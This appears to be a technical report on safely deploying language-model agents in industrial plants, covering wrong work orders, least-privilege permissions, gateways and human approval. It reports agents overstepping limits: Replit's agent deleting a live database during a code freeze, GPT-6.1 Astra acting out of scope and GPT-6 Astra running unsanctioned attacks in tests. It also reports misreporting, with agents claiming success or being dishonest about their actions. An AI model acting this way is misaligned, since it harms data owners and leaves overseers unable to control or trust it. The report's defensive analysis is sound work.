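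Closing an order without doing the work has the opposite effect. Suppose technicians fitted a bearing in January 2025 and should replace it every year. In January 2026, the agent misreads the note "bearing ready for fitting" as meaning that the work is finished, and closes the order. The maintenance system schedules the next replacement for January 2027, so the old bearing has to last two years. If it fails in March 2026, the history will show that a new bearing failed after two months, when in fact the old one failed after 14. Engineers may then wrongly blame the supplier.

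A wrong equipment number on a work order makes the maintenance histories of two machines inaccurate. If the agent records a repair of P-101A under P-101B, P-101A will look more reliable than it is and P-101B less reliable.

Work orders are also used in later diagnoses. Industrial data rarely include reliable fault labels, so Löwenmark and colleagues instead use past work orders and notes from the analysts who follow up alarms. Their agents base maintenance recommendations on similar past cases, so a false record can influence later recommendations.

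An agent can reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose four of ten past vibration problems came from worn bearings. The agent blames the bearing in the next ten cases and enters this as the failure code without waiting for an inspection. Bearings now account for 14 of the 20 recorded cases, or 70%, although nobody has found another worn one. If the agent uses this share as its starting point, it will be more confident in the same diagnosis next time. Keeping the agent's diagnosis and the technician's finding in separate fields prevents this, as long as the statistics use only the finding.

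Work order histories written by people also have faults. In the AssetOpsBench work orders, the wording varies widely, and the dates only loosely match those of the sensor readings and alerts.

### Questions about work orders

In AssetOpsBench, two smaller models did far worse on work orders than on sensor data or diagnosis. Patel and colleagues report these results for a design in which a coordinating agent uses specialist agents as tools.

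| Type of task | Granite 3.3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Failure modes | 18 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Forecasts and anomalies | 19 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| Work orders | 2 of 36 | 7 of 36 |

Granite completed 80% of the tasks in the first three rows and 6% of the work-order tasks. Llama completed 77% and 19%. Another table in the study lists 40 successes for Granite, not 52, on what appear to be the same 65 non-work-order tasks. Even with that lower score of 62%, the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

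The tools probably explain part of it. Only the work-order specialist relies on code it writes itself, which fails more often than calls to fixed functions. A small model may interpret the question correctly but use the wrong column name in its code.

The tasks are also harder for the model. The records span ten linked types, including orders, events, alerts, equipment and 137 failure codes. Some questions, such as whether rising repair work justifies replacing a machine, cover the whole 11-year history. Patel and colleagues attribute the low scores to procedural, multi-step coordination. Separating this explanation from the effect of the tools would require testing the same small models on the same questions with fixed functions.

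Work-order text alone probably didn't make the 36 tasks hard. The nearly perfect asset-health result in the same study came from 42 tasks based on industrial work orders, and a domain expert confirmed over 90% of the answers. Those 42 tasks were different, so they don't show which feature made the 36 hard.

Larger models may also have less trouble. GPT-4.1 completed about half of the tasks outside the first three rows. Those tasks include the work orders, but also the tasks for several specialists. Patel and colleagues suggest using small models for sensor data and diagnosis, and more capable ones for planning and coordination.

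These tasks require only analysis and recommendations. Measuring how often an agent creates a wrong order requires checking the records after the agent changes them.

### Tests that inspect the records

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) presents such a test for purchasing and manufacturing. Its benchmark, ERP-Bench, has 300 tasks in Odoo 19, a widely used open-source ERP system. Ten people with at least five years of ERP experience helped design the tasks.

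In one of the easier tasks, four customers order 32 sound-absorbing panels, and the warehouse has 27. One supplier would sell the missing five, but its price would leave too little profit. Two others deliver too late. A fourth is cheap and fast enough but has a minimum order of 11, so the simplest valid plan is to buy 11. The agent must then create the sales and purchase orders, with the right dates and prices, and link each purchase to the customers it serves.

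Software checks the final records, not the agent's own report. The table shows the share of runs that met every mandatory business rule when the models worked by writing code, operating the web pages, or clicking on screenshots. Each model attempted every task five times with each method, except where noted.

| Model | Code | Web pages | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 12.7% | 9.5% |
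| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.5% | 40.1% | 34.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.7% | 2.8% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.4% | 1.7% | 0% (stopped early) |

The ten complete combinations averaged 25.9%, and 17.4% of runs also earned full marks for the best plan and correct links between records. These averages include some very weak combinations, so GPT-5.5 with code is a better guide to what a good agent could do. It still broke a rule or failed to finish in four of ten runs.

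A task has 84 checks on average, and a run fails if it breaks a single business rule, so most records in a failed run may be correct. When agents kept to the rules, they usually found plans close to the best one. The agents' main weakness was breaking explicit rules, especially in complex tasks. Across all methods, 41.5% of runs met every rule on easy tasks and 11.4% on hard ones.

Timing was the most frequent problem when agents wrote code, affecting 69% of the failed runs that the researchers could classify. A maintenance agent would make the same mistake if it scheduled a repair for Monday but the bearing it needed arrived on Thursday. Some runs failed in more than one way, and 38% had errors in links, statuses, invoices or the handling of existing records, compared with 79% when agents used web pages. This category includes both wrong and missing changes, so it only roughly indicates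 how often agents damage records.

Individual runs show how such errors arise:

- GLM-5.1 ordered components and immediately recorded them as received, without waiting for the suppliers' delivery times. It later cancelled two production orders and created new ones, but kept the component purchases that belonged to the cancelled orders.
- GPT-5.5, working with web pages, noticed that a supplier would deliver too late and ordered from it anyway.
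- GPT-5.5, working with screenshots, established that the stock was sufficient but still created a purchase order. It planned to buy 19 units at $865.41 each, about $16,400 in total, although its reasoning called the order "not strictly necessary".

Agents can make additional errors when they operate software through its screens. In one run, GPT-5.5 saw a blank line in a sales order and continued without checking what the system had saved. GPT-5.5 also cost more per task with web pages ($17.65) than with code ($5.28). The two methods differ in other ways too, but a plant has little reason to make an agent click through forms if the software offers a direct interface.

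*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026), an earlier case study by the same company, explains why the ERP system doesn't catch these errors. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on 20 business tasks in Odoo. Claude scored above 80% on the ten easy ones, but performance broke down as the number of rules grew. Odoo rejected malformed entries but accepted valid ones that violated company policy, and the agents almost always reported success.

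In one task, an agent was supposed to buy only from American suppliers. The system stored each supplier's country, but the agent's code searched the supplier names for words such as "American" and "Northern". In another, the agent had to dispose of LED boards damaged by condensation. It assumed that they were in a refrigerator and searched for a storage location of that name. When it found nothing, it concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away, although they were in the warehouse. Similarly, a maintenance agent that searched for an invented part number could find nothing and conclude that the part was out of stock.

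Both studies use invented companies, and neither covers maintenance. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that their instructions are more explicit than many real requests. A planner who writes "sort out the bearing on P-101", for example, leaves the agent to find the rules itself.

### Changes the agent doesn't see

An accepted entry can trigger changes in other records. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this in ServiceNow, a business platform for managing IT equipment and support, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows.

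In one example, an agent assigns two devices to an employee. The employee now has more than three devices, which triggers a workflow that lowers their security clearance. The lower clearance conflicts with devices the employee already had, which another workflow is designed to take away. The agent receives a success message for each assignment but no message about either workflow.

A maintenance system could have a similar chain, in which closing an order resets the next service date and cancels a planned inspection. An agent that closed the wrong order would then also cancel the inspection that might have revealed the mistake.

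When Gupta and colleagues showed agents a log of every changed field, success rates rose up to sevenfold. The agent with the largest gain must therefore have succeeded at most about 14% of the time without the log. Such logs can be slow and expensive to produce, and often require extra access rights. For a work order, a shorter list of the new service date, the reserved parts and any orders that changed status might be enough.

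### Preventing and correcting wrong entries

Creating work orders as drafts gives the broadest protection. In most systems, a draft order reserves no parts and posts no costs, so 24 drafts for P-101A would waste some of the planner's time but not €8,400. The search for open orders has to include drafts, or they will pile up unnoticed.

Software can guard against false completion by requiring evidence before it closes a work order. Drafts don't prevent this error, because the order already exists. For a bearing replacement, the software could check that the storeroom issued a bearing, that a technician recorded hours and that the vibration has fallen. The vibration reading is the best evidence, since a technician can collect a bearing without fitting it.

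Mandatory reference data requires the agent to choose from existing equipment numbers, parts and codes. This prevents invented part numbers, but the agent can still choose the 6310 if the list includes every bearing in the storeroom. Restricting the choice to parts listed for P-101A would exclude it, if that list is correct. Software can also fill in the price from the supplier's current offer instead of accepting one from the agent. None of these controls helps if the agent has chosen the wrong pump.

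A mandatory failure code field needs an "unknown" option. Without one, the agent has to choose a cause before anyone has inspected the equipment, and its guess enters the maintenance history as a fact.

Some errors will get through, and accountants usually correct the accounts with reversing entries. If the ERP system has charged €400 for a bearing to the wrong pump, an accountant adds an entry of minus €400 to cancel the charge and another to charge the right pump. All three entries remain visible, so an auditor can follow the correction.

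The reversal has to include everything that depended on the original entry. GLM-5.1 left dependent purchases behind, and Rana and Ivanov conclude that it should have cancelled them and created new ones instead of editing the links on confirmed purchases. Software can find the dependent records if each one includes the number of the work order that caused it.

A reversal can't recover the hours technicians spent on the wrong pump, and a supplier may refuse to take a part back. The reversal also corrects only the costs, so the failure code remains in the maintenance history until someone marks the order as void, and the failure statistics have to exclude void orders.

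## Permissions limited to the task

An agent can change the wrong setpoint or release a false work order only if its account allows it to. Security engineers limit this risk through least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the permissions its current task needs. Fewer of the model's mistakes then affect pumps or purchase orders, although the model makes just as many.

### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

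The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an existing login. Suppose an engineer lets an agent use her own login to investigate the vibration on pump P-101A. That login also allows it to rewrite control logic, change alarm limits and stop machines across the site, but the agent needs perhaps five readings and the pump's repair history. Fu and Gabriel counted 120,742 signals at one gas power plant, and five would be 0.004% of them.

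A shared service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, can be worse because it has all the rights needed by every program that uses it. If one program reads the historian, another places purchase orders and a third sends recipes to PLCs, an agent on the same account can do all three.

Sharing an account also makes errors hard to trace. For example, the log shows that the shared account "maint_svc" changed a setpoint at 14:05, but not whether the agent did it or who had asked for the change. Disabling the account to stop the agent would also stop the other programs that use it. CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in OT therefore recommends logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. A useful log entry would also name the person the agent acted for, the task and the model version.

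Plants keep shared accounts because some control equipment supports only one account, and because an operator who has to act within seconds can't wait for a personal login. Zero trust means checking identity and context at each access, instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), an April guide from five US agencies, still accepts that operators may share privileged accounts on existing systems, and suggests keeping the passwords in a vault that can change them easily. An agent has less need to share an account, because software can fetch its own credentials almost instantly. Where a device has only one account, an intermediate program can use it for the agent and record which agent made each request.

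### What a narrow permission contains

A permission can restrict the system, equipment, operation, range of values, rate and duration. The table applies all six restrictions to the task of finding out why P-101A is vibrating and drafting a work order if it needs one.

| Operation | System | Equipment | Values | Rate | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tags | Historian | Five named tags on P-101A | Past 12 months | 10 queries a minute | 30 minutes |
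| Search work orders | Maintenance system | P-101A | All dates | 10 searches a minute | 30 minutes |
| Create a work order | Maintenance system | P-101A | Status "draft" only | One in total | 30 minutes |
| Change a setpoint | PLC | None | None | None | None |

The five tags could be bearing vibration, outlet flow, suction pressure, motor speed and running status.

The equipment column can catch an error that range checks and interlocks miss. The maintenance system would normally accept a valid entry for the wrong pump, but if the permission covers only P-101A, a draft for P-101B fails with an error message. This works only if the operator picked the right pump at the start. The operator should therefore select it from an on-screen equipment list instead of relying on the model's reading of "P-101".

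A permission needs both a value limit and a rate limit. Suppose a different task lets the agent change the flow by at most 5 m³ per hour in each command. With no rate limit, the agent could send ten commands in a minute and change the flow by 50 m³ per hour. If the permission allows one command every ten minutes and lasts for 30 minutes, the agent can send three commands and change the flow by at most 15 m³ per hour. The total change can't exceed the largest allowed step multiplied by the number of commands.

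A permission that opens for 30 minutes twice a week is open for 52 hours a year instead of 8,760. The risk falls by a smaller factor, because most mistakes happen while the agent is working on its task. The time limit blocks actions after the task, such as a late retry or a run that someone forgot to cancel.

### Three permissions for one action

An agent acts on someone's behalf, so its own permissions are not enough to decide what it may do. An action should go ahead only if the user, the agent and the task each permit it.

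| Requested action | User | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator asks for the vibration on P-101A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| The agent drafts an order for P-101B by mistake | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| An operator asks for a new flow setpoint on P-101A | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| A visiting contractor asks for a draft order on P-101A | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The last row shows why the user's rights matter. The contractor may read plant data but not create orders. If the software checked only the agent's rights, anyone who could use the agent could do everything it can do, and might exceed their own rights without intending harm or even noticing.

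Many systems add the permissions of different roles together. When an OPC UA server gives one connection several roles, it allows whatever any one of them allows. An agent that connects with both the operator's role and its own could therefore change a setpoint that its own role doesn't let it change. Engineers have to give the agent a single narrow role, or use separate software to calculate which permissions both roles share before the request reaches the server.

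If an alarm starts the agent, there is no user whose permissions can be checked. A named owner of the automatic task can take the user's place, so that the agent never gets a permission the owner lacks.

An agent should not write its own permissions, because it can include the wrong pump in them as easily as in a tool call. Engineers can instead prepare a permission template for each common task and let software fill in the equipment. A plant could match tasks to permissions much as Fu and Gabriel's assistant matches questions to fixed query plans, and show the operator the resulting permissions before the agent starts.

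### Why an instruction is not a permission

Permission limits are still necessary when the agent's instructions include "never change a setpoint". The instruction makes such a call less likely, but the tool is still available and the account still has write access. The model that has to follow the instruction also makes mistakes, such as misreading dates and dropping minus signs. Someone can also write text that manipulates the agent when it reads it, and a limit outside the model still holds in that case.

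An incident in ordinary IT shows the difference. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted data from his production database of live records. Tom's Hardware reports that this happened during a code freeze, a command to leave everything unchanged. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a 20 July post that NDTV reproduces, and wrote that it should "never be possible".

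Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by hand. When he asked why it had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That reply is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Masad announced three changes: automatically separating development databases from production ones, making old data easier to restore, and adding a "planning-only" mode. Separation protects the live records even if the model ignores a freeze, because an agent in the development copy has no connection to them. In a plant, engineers could let an agent experiment on a test controller that has no route to the PLC running P-101A.

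Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly over what it calls "scope authorization". According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, which gives plants another reason to keep the record of an agent's actions in the software that executes its calls.

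Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but worse at staying in scope. In a plant, a persistent model may respond to a refused tool call by looking for another way to reach its goal, so permissions have to restrict every route to the equipment, not only the obvious tool.

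The UK's AI Security Institute measured such behaviour when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model carried out an unsanctioned attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of a smaller set of runs. Some attacks came after explicit instructions that anything not listed was out of scope. In other runs, the model reasoned that an action was outside its scope and took it anyway, for instance because it judged the action harmless.

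These percentages show that a model can break a clearly written limit even when it has understood it, which removes the main argument for relying on better wording. They don't predict what an agent would do with a pump, because the tasks concerned hacking, the institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have suspected a simulation.

### Enforcement outside the model

Suppose the operator picks P-101A from the list and starts the investigation. A login server issues a token, a signed record that names the operator, the agent, the task and the permitted actions. The token expires after 30 minutes. The software around the model attaches the token to each tool call. The model never receives the token, so it can't alter the token or copy it into an answer.

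The calls go to a gateway, a program that holds the only connections to the plant and business systems. For each call, the gateway

1. checks the token's signature and expiry time,
2. compares the requested system, equipment, operation and values with the token,
3. counts the calls already made,
4. forwards the request or returns a refusal, and logs the result.

Because the agent has no passwords of its own, it can't bypass the gateway by writing a script that contacts the historian directly. A firewall should block that route as well.

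A token usually stays valid until it expires, even if an administrator withdraws the operator's rights sooner. A short lifetime limits how long the token can outlast those rights. For longer jobs, the software can request a new token, which triggers another check of the operator's rights. CISA's zero trust guide recommends the same approach, called just-in-time access, for people with privileged accounts. Plants already use it to limit equipment suppliers' remote connections to an agreed maintenance period.

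The systems behind the gateway should also enforce their own limits, because a mistake in the gateway's rules could otherwise give the agent access to everything the gateway can reach. An OPC UA server can allow the agent's role to read five variables but not to write to any variable or call any method. If the agent tries to write, the server returns an error. In an ERP system, an authorisation typically combines an activity, such as display, create or release, with a type of document and a part of the company. A rule could let the agent create draft orders at one site but not release them. Such rules often can't be narrower than a site or department, so the gateway has to limit the agent to P-101A.

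Older controllers may not enforce permissions at all. According to CISA, most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, so a PLC may accept a write from any computer that can reach it. The guide lists read and write permissions for individual tags among the measures plants can use, but also recommends controls around equipment that can't check permissions itself. Replacing that equipment would take a long time. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies commonly use production machines for 10 to 15 years or longer, and that a secure version of the Modbus protocol appeared only in 2018 and few plants have adopted it.

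Sain and colleagues built a gateway for such equipment because they found no published one that focused on security. It presents old devices to the rest of the network through a secured OPC UA server. In laboratory tests that ran real control logic on simulated moulding machines and robots, a request took less than 2.6 milliseconds end to end. At that speed, 31 tool calls, the most that Fu and Gabriel's agent made for one question, would take about 0.08 seconds. The tests measured speed and computing load but did not include permissions for agents. Checking a token would add some time, but probably too little for an operator to notice.

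### Zones, conduits and outbound data

A network can block some actions before any software checks a permission. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a plant's network into zones, each with its own security requirements. The zones exchange data only through conduits, which are typically firewalls or data diodes. A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction.

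For P-101A, the PLC and the SCADA screen could share one zone, with the historian in another. The agent and the maintenance system would be in the business zone. A buffer zone between the plant and business zones holds a copy of the historian. If a data diode connects the historian to the copy, the agent can read old vibration data, but no command can travel back to the pump. The safety instrumented system belongs in its own zone, with no conduit from the agent.

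In its December guidance, CISA prefers that the plant push the required data out to the AI system, or that a broker pass them on, without giving the system standing access to the OT network. For data going to business networks, the guidance recommends one-way transfer with a monitored storage area in between. The guidance is voluntary and includes no measurements of how well this arrangement works.

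A copy brings back the problem of old readings, and the agent can't reread a tag directly from the controller. A diode also blocks acknowledgements, so if data is lost on the way, the sending side can't detect the loss and the copy has a gap. Software on the receiving side should therefore number the updates and mark any that are missing.

When a task needs a fresh reading or a command, a program in the plant zone can poll the broker every few seconds for new requests, check them against the permissions and execute those that are permitted. The firewall can block all incoming connections because the plant side opens each one. But requests still enter the plant, so the pump's protection depends on how well the program checks them.

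Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant that follows IEC 62443 should have little risk from AI built into control products, because the network blocks any communication that isn't explicitly allowed. This is convincing for unwanted connections, but it doesn't cover an agent that sends a wrong value through an allowed connection. CISA adds that firewalls can have overly permissive rules and that people can bridge even physically separate networks.

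Agents also add a new difficulty to keeping office and plant systems separate, because their appeal lies in combining plant data with business records. CISA advises against directly connecting the office and plant login systems. A single token that gave access to both the maintenance system and the PLC would create the link this advice is meant to prevent. The agent therefore needs a separate identity on each side, and engineers have to keep the two sets of permissions consistent.

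### What restrictions cost

It is unknown how many harmful actions such permissions would block in a plant, or how many useful tasks they would cause to fail. The tests of industrial agents in AssetOpsBench and on Hofmann and colleagues' controller did not compare the same agent with wide and narrow permissions.

Food Engineering reports that 13% of the organisations in IBM's 2025 study had data breaches involving their AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Without knowing what share of the organisations that had no breach also lacked these controls, we can't tell whether their absence made a difference. The study also concerns breaches, not agents' own mistakes.

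Existing results give a rough idea of how much an agent could still do if it were banned from making changes. It could attempt every AssetOpsBench task with read-only access, and control made up only a tenth of the purposes in the review by Henkel and colleagues. An agent that may not change setpoints could still serve most of the other purposes, although some of those need permission to create records.

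Restricting what an agent can read may have greater drawbacks. The change logs that helped the agents in Gupta and colleagues' test often require extra access rights, and an agent without those rights can't see the side effects of its own entries. In the pump example, a half-closed valve upstream might be causing the vibration, but the agent would miss it because the valve's position isn't among the five tags.

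A system that silently leaves out records the agent's account may not see is more dangerous than one that refuses the request, because the agent cannot tell that anything is missing. If the account covers only the last two years of work orders, a search for earlier bearing failures can return an empty list, and the agent reports that there were none. The gateway should return "access denied" or "records before 2024 not included", and the agent should include that message in its answer to the operator.

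For most tasks, broad read access with narrow write access is a reasonable compromise. The agent could read all the cooling system's tags but create a draft only for P-101A. It would then find the half-closed valve without increasing the possible damage from a wrong entry.

Even rare refusals can affect many tasks. If the gateway wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate calls and the refusals are independent, 26% of tasks that need ten tool calls run into at least one refusal (1 − 0.97^10). With 31 calls, the share is 61%. In practice, refusals would probably cluster in the few tasks whose templates lack a tag, which would lower these figures. Plant staff can find missing tags by checking the calls in an existing log against a new template before enforcing it. They can then compare the number of legitimate calls it would refuse with the number of wrong calls it would stop.

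Read access also needs limits, because a query can overload old equipment. A year of one-second readings from 200 tags is 6.3 billion values, while 30 days of one-minute readings from five tags is 216,000. Sain and colleagues note that PLCs may also accept only a few connections at a time. If several agent runs each open one, the SCADA screen might fail to connect, and operators would be unable to monitor the pump. An agent that searches the network for devices is riskier still. CISA warns that active scanning can knock an old device offline.

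Rate limits, a maximum period per query and a gateway that shares one connection among all clients address most of this. In a fictional planning example for a generator, CISA's December guidance caps network use during data collection at 80% of capacity. A real plant would have to find its own limit. The gateway can also reduce the load on the PLC by answering repeated queries from memory, as long as it passes on the original timestamp.

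The administrative work is a stronger objection. A site with 500 machines and 40 kinds of task has 20,000 combinations, and nobody will maintain a separate permission for each. Forty templates, one for each kind of task, are manageable if they look up the machine's tags in a register. But a wrong entry in the register would give the agent access to the wrong equipment.

Changing the templates also takes effort, because CISA wants plants to send every change to their access policies through a formal review that covers engineering, safety, operations and maintenance. Adding one tag could take days. If access comes too slowly, people find ways around the system, and the easiest is to lend the agent an engineer's login again. The guide similarly warns that staff will turn to unapproved tools if just-in-time access doesn't arrive promptly. It also says people must have emergency access. Operators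 should therefore be able to reach P-101A through SCADA without going through the agent's gateway, so that a gateway failure stops only the agent.

### Mistakes within the permitted scope

The most serious limitation of permissions is that they can't block a wrong action without also blocking right actions of the same kind. In Hofmann and colleagues' test, the models needed write access to the controller's variables to do the task. Limiting each instruction to one change per variable might have stopped the repeated executions, but it would not have stopped the sign errors, because raising the speed by 10 requires the same permission as lowering it.

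The agent can also make mistakes within its permission for the pump investigation. It may read the right tags but blame the bearing when the shafts are misaligned, then use its one draft for the wrong repair.

A wrong instruction can reach the pump through a permitted route. The agent is not allowed to change the setpoint, but it can write "raise the flow to 50" in a draft work order. If a technician follows it, the setpoint changes under the technician's name and permissions. The gateway lets the draft through because the agent is permitted to write it, so catching the error depends on how carefully the technician reads the draft.

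## Human approval, fallback and staged deployment

Permissions can't block a wrong action of a permitted kind, so many plants require a person to approve the agent's proposed actions before they reach the equipment. CISA's December 2025 guidance recommends this, and adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can generate plausible but false information. For pump P-101, an agent should therefore never decide whether the compressor may keep running without cooling water.

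For other decisions, CISA advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decision. It also advises them to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of AI performance, and to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

The guidance is voluntary, leaves the thresholds to each plant, and includes no figures on how often a human approver catches an AI's mistake.

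### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the agent proposes lowering the flow on P-101A to reduce its vibration. An operator who sees only "Reduce flow to protect the bearing?" and an approval button has no information with which to check the proposal. The table shows what a more useful request could contain.

| Information | Example | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source readings | Bearing vibration on P-101A: 7.4 mm/s | Wrong pump or tag |
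| Age and quality | Vibration read at 14:02, Good; compressor temperature read at 13:40, Good | Stale reading |
| Proposed change | Flow setpoint on P-101A from 50 to 42 m³ per hour | Wrong direction, size or unit |
| Expected effect | Vibration below 5 mm/s in ten minutes; compressor warms from 71 to 76 °C, with a limit of 85 °C | Unwanted side effect |
| Alternatives | Switch to the standby pump, or change nothing and inspect tomorrow | Better option overlooked |

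Ordinary software should fill in the first three rows from the plant's records and the tool call. The last two rows are predictions, so the request should state whether they come from a simulation or the language model. The alternatives should always include "Change nothing", because the model could otherwise offer only options that make its proposal look good.

An approval should cover only the exact tool call the operator saw. If the agent then changes a value in that call, for example from 42 to 40, the software should ask again. The request should also expire when the oldest reading it relies on expires. If nobody answers, the software should not send the command.

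A clearer screen may not improve an operator's decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect. With a new screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In a plant, such a screen could make an operator more confident in a wrong approval.

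### Four minutes per proposal

If an agent sends 120 proposals during an eight-hour shift, an operator who does nothing else has four minutes for each. But operators also have to watch the process, respond to alarms and talk to technicians. If the operator can spend a quarter of the shift on approvals, each proposal gets one minute. If a proper check takes four minutes, the operator can check 30 proposals in that time and has to reject the other 90, leave them waiting or approve them without a proper check.

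Proposals also arrive in bursts. After a trip, the agent might send 20 in ten minutes, which leaves 30 seconds to review each when the operator is busiest and the readings change fastest.

Most operators of agents depend on people to check the results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of these systems, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

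It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At four minutes per review, 120 proposals would require about 188 minutes of review for the first system and 142 for the second. A plant that compares agents only by accuracy would miss this difference in review time.

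Reviewing only some proposals saves time if the software selects the right ones. The agent's confidence is a poor basis for selecting them, since it barely distinguished good work from bad in the software-repair tests by Kaddour and colleagues. Fixed rules based on a proposal's possible consequences are safer. For example, the operator could review every change to a pump without a standby, while the software sends routine draft work orders to a planner who reads them the next morning.

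### How people rely on automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on wrong advice. An operator might miss a fault on pump P-101 because the agent reported none, or slow down a healthy pump because the agent recommended it.

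The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. An approval screen should therefore make it as easy to reject or edit a proposal as to accept it. Requiring a written explanation for rejection but only one click for approval encourages people to approve.

Evidence on language-model agents comes mainly from office and programming work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or wrong without any visible failure. Participants often missed the hidden defects but felt highly confident. They made generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a defect, and some saw such evidence but misread it.

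A wrong setpoint within the permitted range is a hidden defect of this kind. A generic check would confirm that 42 m³ per hour is in range. Looking up how hot the compressor became the last time the flow was 42 m³ per hour would be more informative. The approval request could suggest one such check, although the study did not test whether this helps.

In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI system, apparently not a language model, that detected the fault early, explained its possible consequences and listed the steps to take. Another group had the same prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI.

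In the two simpler scenarios, the group with AI advice reacted and recovered faster and performed better overall. In the third, the reactor was at risk of overheating and alarms flooded the screen. The only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The analysis included only 21 people in each of these groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

Amazu and colleagues found fewer errors in the overheating scenario when alarms were sorted by priority, which requires no AI, than when they were unsorted. This was one of about 30 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. None of the scenarios was designed to test how people respond to wrong advice.

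Experienced operators may be less prone to automation bias than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Among the nine, the evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks. Several others in that group used paid online workers with no stake in the result, whereas an operator responsible for P-101 has a better reason to check.

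That reason may not be enough late in a busy shift. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under cognitive load. Research on time pressure is less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, concludes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

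Relying on an agent could also weaken the skills that operators need when it fails. CISA warns of this but doesn't measure it, and it is unknown how quickly operators would lose these skills if a language-model agent made the routine adjustments. CISA argues that human oversight keeps people in practice, but this is only partly convincing because operators who approve an agent's setpoints don't practise choosing them.

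Regular drills without the agent would give that practice and measure any decline. Before introducing the agent, a plant could time how long operators take to recover from a simulated fault, then repeat the drill every six months. CISA also suggests training staff to check AI output against other sources, including their own senses. At P-101, for example, an operator can check the agent's output by walking to the pump and listening to it.

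### Why approval alone is not enough

The number of wrong commands that reach the plant depends on the approver as well as the agent. If N is the number of proposals, e the share that is wrong and c the share of wrong proposals that the operator catches, the number that gets through is

N × e × (1 − c)

The table applies this to 120 proposals per shift, with invented rates.

| Agent's error rate | Share caught | Wrong proposals | Wrong approvals |
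|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 12 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 12 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 70% | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 2% | 30% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Even an operator who catches nine in ten errors approves more than one wrong command per shift. The last row shows what could happen if the agent improves and the operator becomes less watchful because errors are rare. The agent makes a fifth as many mistakes as in the first row, but almost half as many get past the operator.

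Two approvers who see the same stale reading on the same screen will often make the same mistake, so a second approver helps less than if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, if each approver missed 30% of the errors, both would miss only 9%.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, and that no test before deployment can cover every sequence of actions. It therefore calls for supervision while the agent works. An operator could then stop an investigation that started with the wrong pump, but supervising takes more attention than approving the result.

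Approval is most useful when the operator knows something the agent doesn't. For example, the operator may know that a technician has just opened the panel on P-101A, although nobody has entered this in the maintenance system. Approval can also stop obvious mistakes, but it doesn't make an unreliable agent safe. Some errors still get through, so the plant needs other ways to limit the damage.

A plant can estimate its own catch rate by mixing deliberately wrong proposals, which are blocked from execution, with the real ones. If operators catch 42 of 60, the rate is 70%, give or take about 12 percentage points. These tests take operators' time, so a plant could spread them over several months.

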